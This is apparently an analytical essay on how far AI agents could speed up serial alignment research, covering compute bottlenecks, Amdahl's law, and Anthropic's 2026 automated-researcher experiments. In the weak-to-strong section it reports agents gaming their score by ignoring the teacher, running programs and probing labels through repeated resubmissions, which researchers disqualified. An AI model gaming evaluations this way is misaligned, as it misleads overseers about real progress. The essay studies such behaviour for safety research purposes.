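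His estimate starts from a model trained for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. Copies of the model running on the same chips after training would together generate about 20 million tokens a second, with each stream of text running at perhaps 50. He then assumed that 100 tokens, generated in ten parallel streams of ten tokens each, do as much for alignment as one second of a human researcher's time.

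The serial part of the calculation has two steps:

- A stream that writes 50 tokens a second, at ten tokens per researcher-second, thinks five times as fast as a person.
- People work about eight hours a day and chips can run for 24, which triples the figure to 15.

Each calendar month therefore contains 15 months of serial research. The total number of tokens determines how many researchers can work in parallel. Finnveden put this at 15,000, which appears to be too low by a factor of three. Each researcher uses ten streams of 50 tokens a second, or 500 tokens a second in all, so his unrounded total of 23 million tokens a second would support 46,000 researchers. He seems to have left the tripling for longer working days out of the total but included it in the factor of 15 he divided by. Correcting this would not change the 15-fold serial speedup.

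Finnveden also considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much compute in four months instead of twelve. He estimated that the developer could then run 100 times as many copies, or 1.5 million researchers, but each would still do only 15 months of work per month. In this calculation, the extra compute would not speed up research whose steps must be done one after another.

The serial part changes a great deal when the formula uses 2026 speeds. The last column applies the formula to one of Soares's 25-year chains, generously assuming that the whole chain is thinking.

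| Speed of each stream | Months of serial thinking per month | Time for a 25-year chain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens/s (Finnveden's assumption) | 15 | 20 months |
| 54 tokens/s (GPT-6 Astra, Standard) | 16 | 19 months |
| 432 tokens/s (GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast at its maximum) | 130 | 2.3 months |
| 750 tokens/s (GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast at its maximum) | 225 | 1.3 months |

Standard speeds are almost exactly what Finnveden assumed, so the improvement comes from the premium services, which reduce the number of copies the developer can run. If Ultrafast's sixfold price reflects six times as much hardware per token, using it would cut output from 23 million tokens a second to under 4 million. The developer could then run either 43,000 researchers who each do 16 months of work or about 900 who each do 130 months. The smaller group would do only a sixth as much work in total, but it would finish Soares's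 programme about eight times sooner because the programme has room for only 184 people.

These figures all depend on Finnveden's guess about tokens, and he wrote that he had more or less made up the figure of 100. Ten tokens a second is about three times the rate of ordinary speech, so the guess isn't obviously too generous to the AI systems. But the result depends heavily on the split into ten parallel streams. If all 100 tokens had to come one after another, the serial factor would fall from 15 to 1.5, and even 750 tokens a second would give only 22.5. Long reasoning texts, in which a model tries an idea, finds a mistake and starts again, look more like one long stream than ten parallel ones.

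### Problems that more processors cannot shorten

Computer scientists describe a computation by its work, W, the total number of steps, and its depth, D, the length of the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. With n processors and no communication delays, a well-organised computation takes at least as long as the larger of W/n and D, and at most W/n + D. Adding processors shrinks W/n towards zero but does not change D.

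A method can have more depth than the problem requires. A child adding two 1,000-digit numbers takes 1,000 dependent steps, working from right to left because each column may need a carry from the one before. A computer circuit can instead work out for every column at once whether it would create a carry or pass one on, then combine these results across pairs of columns, then fours, then eights, finishing in about ten rounds.

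For other problems, nobody knows such a shortcut. One example is squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number N, and repeating this on each new remainder a billion times. A million computers are no faster at this than one, because each squaring needs the previous remainder. Knowledge can still speed it up, because anyone who knows the prime factors of N can skip almost all the steps.

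Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that many important tasks are inherently serial, including some in mathematical reasoning, physical simulation and decision-making over time. They think machine learning has neglected this because so much of its progress came from parallel hardware. A single pass through a language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute. The model can compute more steps by writing out intermediate work over many passes. The long sequence of passes is therefore part of how the model solves hard problems, as well as an engineering nuisance.

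Diffusion models could speed up text generation by producing many tokens at once, because they start with noise and refine the whole output over several rounds. Liu and colleagues show that such models cannot solve inherently serial problems, even though they work in rounds. If the result carries over to research, faster diffusion models will help more with writing up a proof than with finding a long one.

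The theory applies to research much less than its name might suggest. Its results concern exactly defined families of problems that can grow without limit, and they usually depend on unproved conjectures about what parallel machines can do. Aligning an AGI is not such a problem. Researchers can settle for an approximate answer, assume a result and prove it later, or find a different method, as with the carries. So the theory supports Soares's premise that some chains cannot be divided, but it gives no reason to think that alignment contains a 25-year one. The theory also measures the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a chain of fixed depth still finishes eight times sooner if every step is eight times faster.

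### Can thousands of agents turn months into hours?

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of automated alignment researchers built on Anthropic's Claude. Wen and colleagues wrote that thousands of such agents running in parallel could, in principle, do months of human research in hours. Their experiment used nine agents, which spent a combined 800 hours over five days looking for better ways to train a strong model using supervision from a weak one.

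Dividing 800 hours among 1,000 agents gives each 48 minutes. But a training run in the experiment could take nearly two hours, so many agents would run out of time before getting a result. If finding the best method takes ten rounds, each with a two-hour run, the depth is 20 hours. By the formula above, nine agents would then need between 89 and 109 hours, and 1,000 agents between 20 and 21. Adding another 9,000 agents would save less than an hour. If one round were enough, 1,000 agents would finish in under three hours.

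The claim therefore holds for shallow problems, where researchers can list the candidates in advance and test each one separately. Examples include trying 1,000 settings of a known training method and checking a model's behaviour in thousands of situations. The claim fails when researchers need the result of one experiment to choose the next. Six hours leave room for three two-hour rounds of experiments, and a human project lasting several months usually has more.

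Agents could also guess ahead, as in speculative decoding, by running every plausible next experiment before the current one ends. Suppose each result could lead to any of four follow-ups. Running three rounds at once would take 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 experiments instead of three. Six rounds would take 1,365, and ten would take about 350,000. A few thousand agents could save five or six rounds of waiting if someone could list the possible follow-ups in advance, which is usually the hard part of research that needs new concepts.

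Running thousands of copies may not produce thousands of different ideas. When Wen and colleagues let their agents choose their own directions, the agents soon converged on a few, such as having the model train on its own labels. Giving each agent a different starting direction kept the ideas varied and led to faster progress, but a team of thousands would need a very long list of directions.

Faster agents are more useful for deep chains. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) says that the company's researchers often start a batch of experiments in the evening and review the results the next morning. The company expects the faster service to allow several rounds in one working day. At four rounds a day, a chain of 100 rounds would take 25 working days instead of 100. But this works only if the model's thinking takes up most of each round. In the experiment with nine agents, faster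 text generation would have shortened the reasoning between training runs but not the runs themselves.

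## Which research steps stay slow

Most research projects involve both thinking and waiting. Once AI makes the thinking fast, a project's total time depends mainly on the waiting.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967, and the law that bears his name applies equally well to research. Suppose a chain takes people a time T. A share u of that time, the unshortened share, goes on steps that faster thinking does not reduce. AI performs the other steps r times as fast, so the chain now takes uT + (1 − u)T/r. Dividing T by this gives the speed-up of the whole chain:

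v = 1/(u + (1 − u)/r)

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law to scientific progress. In its example, AI speeds up 40 percent of the work 90-fold, but the work as a whole goes only about 1.65 times as fast because the other 60 percent takes as long as before.

For one of Soares's 25-year chains, the formula gives these durations:

| Speed-up of AI's steps (r) | u = 30% | u = 10% | u = 1% |
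|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.3 years | 4.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 50 | 7.9 years | 3.0 years | 9 months |
| 1,000 | 7.5 years | 2.5 years | 3.3 months |
| No limit | 7.5 years | 2.5 years | 3 months |

With r at 50 and u at 10 percent, waiting takes up 2.5 of the three years. Doubling the AI's speed again would save less than three months, while halving the waiting would save 15 months. Waiting takes longer than thinking whenever u exceeds 1/(r + 1), which is about 2 percent when r is 50, so delays that hardly matter to human researchers can take up most of an automated project.

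Some of the waiting is also easy to overlook because it happens outside human working hours. A 12-hour overnight run takes almost none of a researcher's working time, but it fills half of every 24-hour cycle, so even an AI system that thought instantly could only double the pace.

Amdahl's law treats the slow steps as fixed, although money can speed some of them up. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that can move its budget between tasks. In one of his examples, machines that take a third of the budget become infinitely productive. Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5, but Jones gets 2.25, the square of 1.5, because the team spends what it saves on the remaining tasks. If the machines also took on 90 percent of the tasks that people do, the speed-up would be 15 under Amdahl's law and 225 in Jones's model.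 The speed-up therefore depends heavily on whether money can shorten the slow steps.

### What researchers wait for

**Training runs.** *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that training runs can take three months or more. A run is serial because each update to the model's parameters starts from the result of the one before. More chips can process more data per update, which reduces the number of updates, but beyond some point the extra data adds little. Trammell notes that a developer then needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten the run further.

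Better algorithms also shorten experiments that stay the same size. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an estimate that software improvements halve the compute needed for a given capability about every 4.5 months. At that rate, an experiment that takes three months of training today would take about three weeks on the same chips nine months from now. But an experiment that has to use the newest model may not get faster, because the developer has probably used the savings to make that model larger.

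Smaller experiments can save much more time. A run with a thousandth of the compute would take about two hours instead of three months, if it could use all the same chips efficiently. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models to large ones. They can also improve a finished model with further training instead of starting again. Chan, Winter and colleagues think it's unclear how far these workarounds can go.

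**Scarce compute.** Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. More chips would shorten the wait, but chip factories and data centres take years to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory, and four to five for Meta's planned Hyperion data centre. A safety team inside an AI company can get chips much sooner if its managers give it a larger share of those the company already has.

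Without more compute, faster researchers may only lengthen the queue of experiments waiting to run. If agents design experiments 50 times as fast but have the same compute, they can't complete any more experiments of the same size. They can run smaller ones, or skip those whose results they can predict. Running the agents also takes up chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

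Some failures appear only when people use a deployed system. More compute can help find failures that depend on a rare kind of request, because AI systems can play the users in millions of simulated conversations. To be 95 percent confident that a failure happens less than once in a million conversations, testers need about three million conversations without that failure.

Simulation can also compress six months of an agent's work for a customer into a few days. But simulated users may not form the habits that real customers do, or look for weaknesses as persistently as real attackers. Failures that depend on such behavior may only show up after a release. A small release is safer but slower. If a company gives a system to 1 percent of its customers, seeing a given number of rare failures will take 100 times as long as it would with a full release.

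**Human review.** *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions for people to check. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests, in an essay from his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, that this need not hold up the research, because people could evaluate the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem.

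Suppose agents finish four rounds of research a day and a review takes five days. If they wait for approval after every round, each round takes 21 times as long. If they carry on during the review, each mistake forces them to discard 21 rounds, the faulty one and the 20 built on it. This adds about a fifth to the length of the project if one round in 100 contains a mistake, and more than triples the length if one in ten does. Carrying on during review therefore works well only when the research is fairly reliable.

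More compute can run AI reviewers, and better predictions of where mistakes occur can direct people to the results that most need checking. Smaller experiments help only if they are also easier to understand. But a review that informs a decision to release a model has to finish before the release, or it will come too late to prevent the harm.

**Stronger models.** Researchers can't directly study how a model fails until that model exists. More compute could produce it sooner, but its dangers would arrive sooner too. Researchers can train a weaker model to fail in a chosen way, such as by deceiving its users, and test their methods on it. This shows whether a method works against a failure they have thought of, but not which failures a stronger model will develop by itself. Failures are easiest to predict when they grow steadily with model size, and hardest when they depend on an ability no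 current model has.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers disagree about to what extent more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure this kind of trade-off with the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is 1 if companies use twice as much compute per researcher when researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. A higher elasticity means that one input can more easily replace the other. If the elasticity is below 1, a shortage of either input limits what more of the other can achieve.

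The sceptical side includes Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that R&D contributes less to growth than many people assume. On compute, Epoch used an elasticity of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing, because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes this argument and tests it with a standard formula:

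pace of progress = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is compute for experiments and L is thinking, both set to 1 today. ρ is 1 − 1/elasticity. The last column gives Forethought's results for unlimited thinking with no extra compute, and the other columns apply the same formula to smaller increases in thinking.

| Elasticity | 50 times the thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
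| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 5.8 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 7.1 | 32 | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with u at 50 percent. The choice of elasticity makes a moderate difference with 50 times as much thinking and an enormous difference as thinking grows without limit.

Forethought expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1. It points out that manufacturing data typically cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold change. The workers in those data also didn't become smarter or think faster. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments.

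A sceptic can reply that small experiments don't help, because progress depends on experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even as the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which left the world able to run fewer experiments near that size. This is a good argument against the claim that such experiments strictly limit progress. It is a weaker argument against a partial limit, since the number of researchers grew over the same period and may have made up for some of the loss.

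In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity directly. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to examine how each company's compute per employee changed as wages and compute prices changed.

- When they counted raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58. Doubling wages relative to compute prices would lead companies to use six times as much compute per researcher, so thinking and compute replace each other easily.
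- When they counted experiments near the size of the largest models, it was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking without extra experiments achieves nothing.

The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, even though that number is one of the two inputs in the second version.

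Writing later with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call the findings inconclusive. They propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure the results. Companies could save money by using AI agents instead of human teams. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

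How much research depends on compute could decide whether AI research can keep accelerating by itself. Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) includes a calculation in which compute accounts for two thirds of research input. In that case, the returns to extra thinking fall to about a third of what they would otherwise be, which is too low for progress to keep speeding up without more chips.

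### Slow corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland approach the question by imagining three companies. Each gets the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
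| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, after rapid hiring | Among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. They get 50 years of thinking in one calendar year, but in each of those 50 years the company's 10 million chips do only as much computing as 200,000 chips would do in a calendar year.

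Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's progress. They argue that if losing time, staff and talent slows research at least tenfold, gaining them should speed it up by a similar factor. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Someone who expects automation to achieve little has to explain why SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp, or why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra thinking stops helping.

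The two comparisons aren't fully symmetrical. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, which has only five times as many as SlowCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland chose the bigger increase for AutomatedCorp because larger teams waste more effort, and with the penalties they assume for this, both increases are worth about a factor of three. Companies may also have adapted to their current mix of staff and chips, so that losing staff hurts more than gaining them helps. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that this matters much, because research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without making either staff or compute useless.

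Total compute stays the same, so the compute for each year of a researcher's work falls from about 650,000 H100-years at SlowCorp to 2,500 at NormalCorp and one at AutomatedCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest that by then, training a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, might take 15,000 H100-hours. One such run would use up 1.7 years of an AutomatedCorp researcher's allowance, even before subtracting the chips that run the researchers. The researcher would have to choose its experiments much more carefully than people do.

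The estimate of 20 accounts for the amount of compute but not for the time spent waiting for training runs, because Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore differences in how long computations take. A three-month run would feel like 12.5 years to a researcher who thinks 50 times as fast as a person. If AutomatedCorp needed several such runs in a row, its real speed-up would be far below 20.

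A reader commenting on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised the problem that some experiments may need near-frontier models. The reader doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models, or training on human feedback, by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Such models may have been too weak to show whether the ideas worked. Someone replied that a company could choose to work at a smaller scale. Using a thousandth of the training compute might set it back about four years of algorithmic progress, which a company moving 20 times as fast could recover in a few months.

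A safety team has less freedom to make that choice. If other developers or other teams at its company keep training larger models, its methods have to work on those models.

### Cheap and expensive safety projects

Two hypothetical projects would each take a human team a year. The first looks for the internal mechanism by which a small, freely available model deceives its users, and its experiments take a week in total. The second tests whether a change early in training makes a frontier model more honest, which requires a three-month training run and another month of waiting for chips and approval.

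If AI does all the remaining work 50 times as fast, the small-model project takes two weeks, a 26-fold speed-up, and the frontier project takes just over four months, a 2.9-fold speed-up. Even infinitely fast AI would need four months for the frontier project, and a second run after a disappointing result would add three more. Many projects fall in between, such as those that train an existing frontier model for a few more hours or days.

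Small models can sometimes replace most of the frontier runs. Testing ten methods one after another with three-month frontier runs would take two and a half years. A team could instead compare all ten on small models within days and use one frontier run to confirm the winner. This saves more than two years if the ranking on small models holds at full scale. If it doesn't, the team finds out three months later and has full-scale results for only one of the ten methods.

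Theoretical work needs the least compute but may need the most human attention. Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which researchers can check with experiments much as in other sciences, from conceptual research, which people check mainly by thinking about it. He considers the second kind of check comparatively weak, and notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. He hopes that automated empirical research will produce better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

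Soares's 25-year chains consist mostly of conceptual work, so how much of that time would remain after AI speeds up the research may depend less on training runs than on how long people take to understand the results. If reviewers needed six weeks to follow each year's worth of research, they would need nearly three years to follow the full chain, however fast AI produced it. Adding reviewers would help only partly, because anyone checking the last results would have to understand the ideas they build on.

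## What automated alignment researchers have achieved

Two experiments from Anthropic's fellowship programme, published in April and August 2026, put teams of automated researchers to work on alignment problems where a computer could score every attempt. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) calls such tasks crisp. Much of alignment research is fuzzier, meaning that it depends on judgements that experts may disagree about. Both experiments provide enough detail for a rough estimate of how much serial time the agents saved, though neither was designed to measure it.

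### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In Wen and colleagues' April experiment, the nine agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels training examples, many of them wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn from the labels without learning the mistakes. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main task, a weak model with half a billion parameters and a stronger one with four billion had to choose the better of two chatbot answers.

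The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers. It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. Suppose the teacher chooses correctly 60 percent of the time, and a student trained on correct labels does so 80 percent of the time. A student with a score of 0.23 would then choose correctly 64.6 percent of the time, and one with a score of 0.97 would do so 79.4 percent of the time.

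Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a score of 0.23. The agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 0.97 in five more days. Their 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive, but some were unusual. They describe one method, which scored 0.75, as alien. It compared each label with the strong model's internal representation of the data. If the model represented two examples similarly but the teacher had labelled them differently, one of the labels was probably wrong. The method kept the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the model's representation and trained on those.

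Nobody knows how long the two people would have needed to reach 0.97, so the result doesn't translate directly into a speed-up. If they had kept gaining 0.23 a week, they would have needed about 30 days, six times as long as the agents, but research rarely progresses at a steady rate. The comparison is also uneven because the people tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the people's code. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, so some of the gain may come from extra parallel work rather than from completing sequential steps faster.

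A side experiment suggests that the order of steps did matter. When Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents to work through, the results were much worse. Many ideas that sounded principled failed in practice, and the agents wasted compute on them instead of changing course at the first bad signs, as they otherwise would have. Thousands of parallel agents would have to test a long list of ideas all at once, so they would lose some of the benefit of adjusting to early results.

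The agents also seem to have shortened their own chains of experiments. A fixed workflow made them go straight from an untested hypothesis to a full training run, but when they could choose their own steps, they designed quick, small experiments first and committed to full training only if the hypothesis held up. An agent could also read the log of a failed run, find a badly chosen setting and try again, whereas a search based only on final scores might have dropped the idea.

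### How far the results carried over

Wen and colleagues tested two of the agents' methods on new kinds of problems, changing the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 at judging answers to mathematics questions and 0.47 at judging computer code, which was still double the best human result. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, and those guesses were much weaker for code.

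Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, so its failure provides little evidence about the method that scored 0.97. The researchers suspect it failed because they read the large model's preferences too crudely. They also warn that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on.

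In the hazard model, the agents can therefore raise v_S, the speed of safety research, while lowering σ, the safety knowledge that each month of research adds. If a method takes five days to find on small models and two months to adapt to a production model, the experiment measured only the five days.

The agents also tried to game the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted, and worked out the correct label from the change in the score. The researchers caught these attempts and disqualified the entries. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of research, which would also leave an honest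 agent with very little feedback.

### Fixing ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tested agents on ten problems instead of one. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the earlier results and a shared literature survey, wrote up a new training method, and waited for another model to approve its code. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared the score with the other agents. The rules banned agents from using test data or copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

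The score measures how far a method moves the small model from its original result towards a perfect one. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left even one benchmark unimproved. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

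For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures, and they produced 30. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three, however, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours.

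This comparison favours the agents. The human researchers had to submit a method without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts per failure. The agents' best score is also partly luck, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error had a standard deviation of three points, the best one would appear about eight points better than it was. This effect can't explain the gains on the unseen benchmarks, but it could explain a narrow win over a human idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent, but the human figure is an average over six people, and the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human one.

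Chen and colleagues accept that this wasn't a direct contest. They see it as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

The number of rounds the agents completed gives a better estimate of the time saved than their race against the human ideas. If all five agents used their full 48 hours, they spent 240 hours on about 150 methods, or 1.6 hours per method. Each agent would then have completed about 30 rounds in a row and overtaken the best human idea after four. A person who completed one round per working day would need six weeks for 30 rounds, 21 times as long as the agents. At four rounds a day, the person would need about a week and a half, or five times as long. The speed-up for this kind of work is therefore perhaps five to twenty times, if a person would need as many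 rounds as an agent. It would be smaller compared with someone who chose experiments better and so needed fewer rounds.

Training took about 30 of the 96 minutes in each round, so even agents that thought instantly could at most triple this pace. The estimate also depends on training runs being short. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when an AI system works on a task for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. If each round included a three-day run, 30 rounds would take at least three months, however fast the agents thought.

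Some of the methods that made models safer may also have weakened their other abilities. An earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* reports that instruction-following scores fell after treatment for each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, so the methods passed the test. But if the methods had no real effect on instruction following and the ten comparisons were independent, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it could miss moderate damage.

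### Where the ideas came from

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents do better with human guidance. They started agents on a human researcher's idea in 30 new runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well. For this kind of task, a team doesn't seem to lose anything by starting agents without waiting for a person to have an idea.

The agents still relied on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods were variations on one published technique, in which the model trains on its own non-sycophantic answers. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey in a sycophancy test, the best method closed 21 percent of the gap instead of 29. They ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Either way, the agents made quick progress on research that people had already started, and the experiment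 can't show how long they would have taken to start it themselves.

Diversity mattered less than it had in April. Starting five agents from five different human ideas didn't help, and the agents' methods grew slightly more alike over time while their scores kept rising. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that another model judged novel, the winning methods became more original than the human ideas and scored at least as well on the benchmarks. In a separate audit, an AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

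Another trial more closely resembled the hoped-for process in which each generation of AI aligns the next. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training.

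The trial covered only part of the work of aligning a frontier model, though sixty hours is very little time for that work. The early model had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 could change only the data, not the training method. The 65 percent figure comes from the same kind of audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve on, and covers ten failures that people had already named. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. As they point out, an agent has nothing to work towards if a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it.

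### Choosing what to work on

Where no benchmark exists, someone has to judge which projects are worth doing, an ability researchers call taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models have this ability by asking them to choose between pairs of AI safety research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced safety researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement was low at first, at an estimated 53 percent, and rose to 68 percent for judgements the researchers felt strongly about after the discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only strong judgements where the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the judgement on a given pair 77 percent of the time.

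The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50. Almost every model's score was statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the results are too imprecise to rank the models. But they suggest that a model can be very good at carrying out tasks and still be poor at judging research proposals.

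The test may underestimate both the researchers and the models. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 had used few tokens and apparently had no web search. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 percent, on pairs that answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each one addressed it. The correct answers are also people's opinions, because nobody carried out the projects to see which worked.

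Two studies from other fields also find weaknesses, but their findings differ on where those weaknesses are. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature in four research areas up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what people published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from AI, gave the lowest marks to ideas that no human paper shared. This suggests that the unusual ideas were mostly weak rather than opportunities people had missed.

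*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found nearly the reverse in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher in the field had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader tests of experimental taste, in which AI systems' ability to direct their own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. The studies' different standards may explain part of the conflict, since a model can design a good study that looks nothing like what people went on to publish.

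Poor taste in choosing projects may slow research only modestly. Suppose a team has two possible projects, only one of which works, and must finish a project to learn whether it works. A team that picks correctly 77 percent of the time will need 1.23 project lengths on average, and a team that picks correctly 60 percent of the time will need 1.40, or 14 percent longer. This assumes that agreeing with researchers is as good as picking what works, which is generous to the researchers. In the August experiment, where a failed attempt took an hour or two, agents could easily make up for a much larger disadvantage. Wen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own results, and wonder whether researchers need taste at all or just a sufficiently varied set of attempts.

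Research taste matters more when there are more options and projects take longer. If only one of ten directions works and each takes a three-month frontier run to test, a team that tries them in random order needs 16.5 months on average, while a team that always ranks the right one among its first two needs at most six months. This assumes that failure eventually becomes obvious. In fuzzy work it may not, and the team may build on the wrong result.

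### Mathematics as a test of long chains

Soares took his examples of slow conceptual work from mathematics and theoretical physics, where progress depends on long chains of reasoning and very little on experiments. Mathematics is therefore a good test of whether such reasoning has to take decades. Hall and Myers observe that AI is now solving extremely complex open problems in mathematics remarkably quickly.

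*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof came via Claude and uses Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

Such results weaken the claim that deep theory needs decades. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but AI did not need decades to find the missing steps.

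But they don't give a speed-up factor. A problem can stay open for 50 years without anyone working on it for all that time, and an AI system starts with everything that people have already worked out. AI systems can also work on many problems at once, so the number they solve depends on parallel effort as well as their speed on each proof. Mathematics also lacks most of the delays that slow down alignment research. There are no training runs to wait for, and a computer can check a formal proof without a human reviewer following it.

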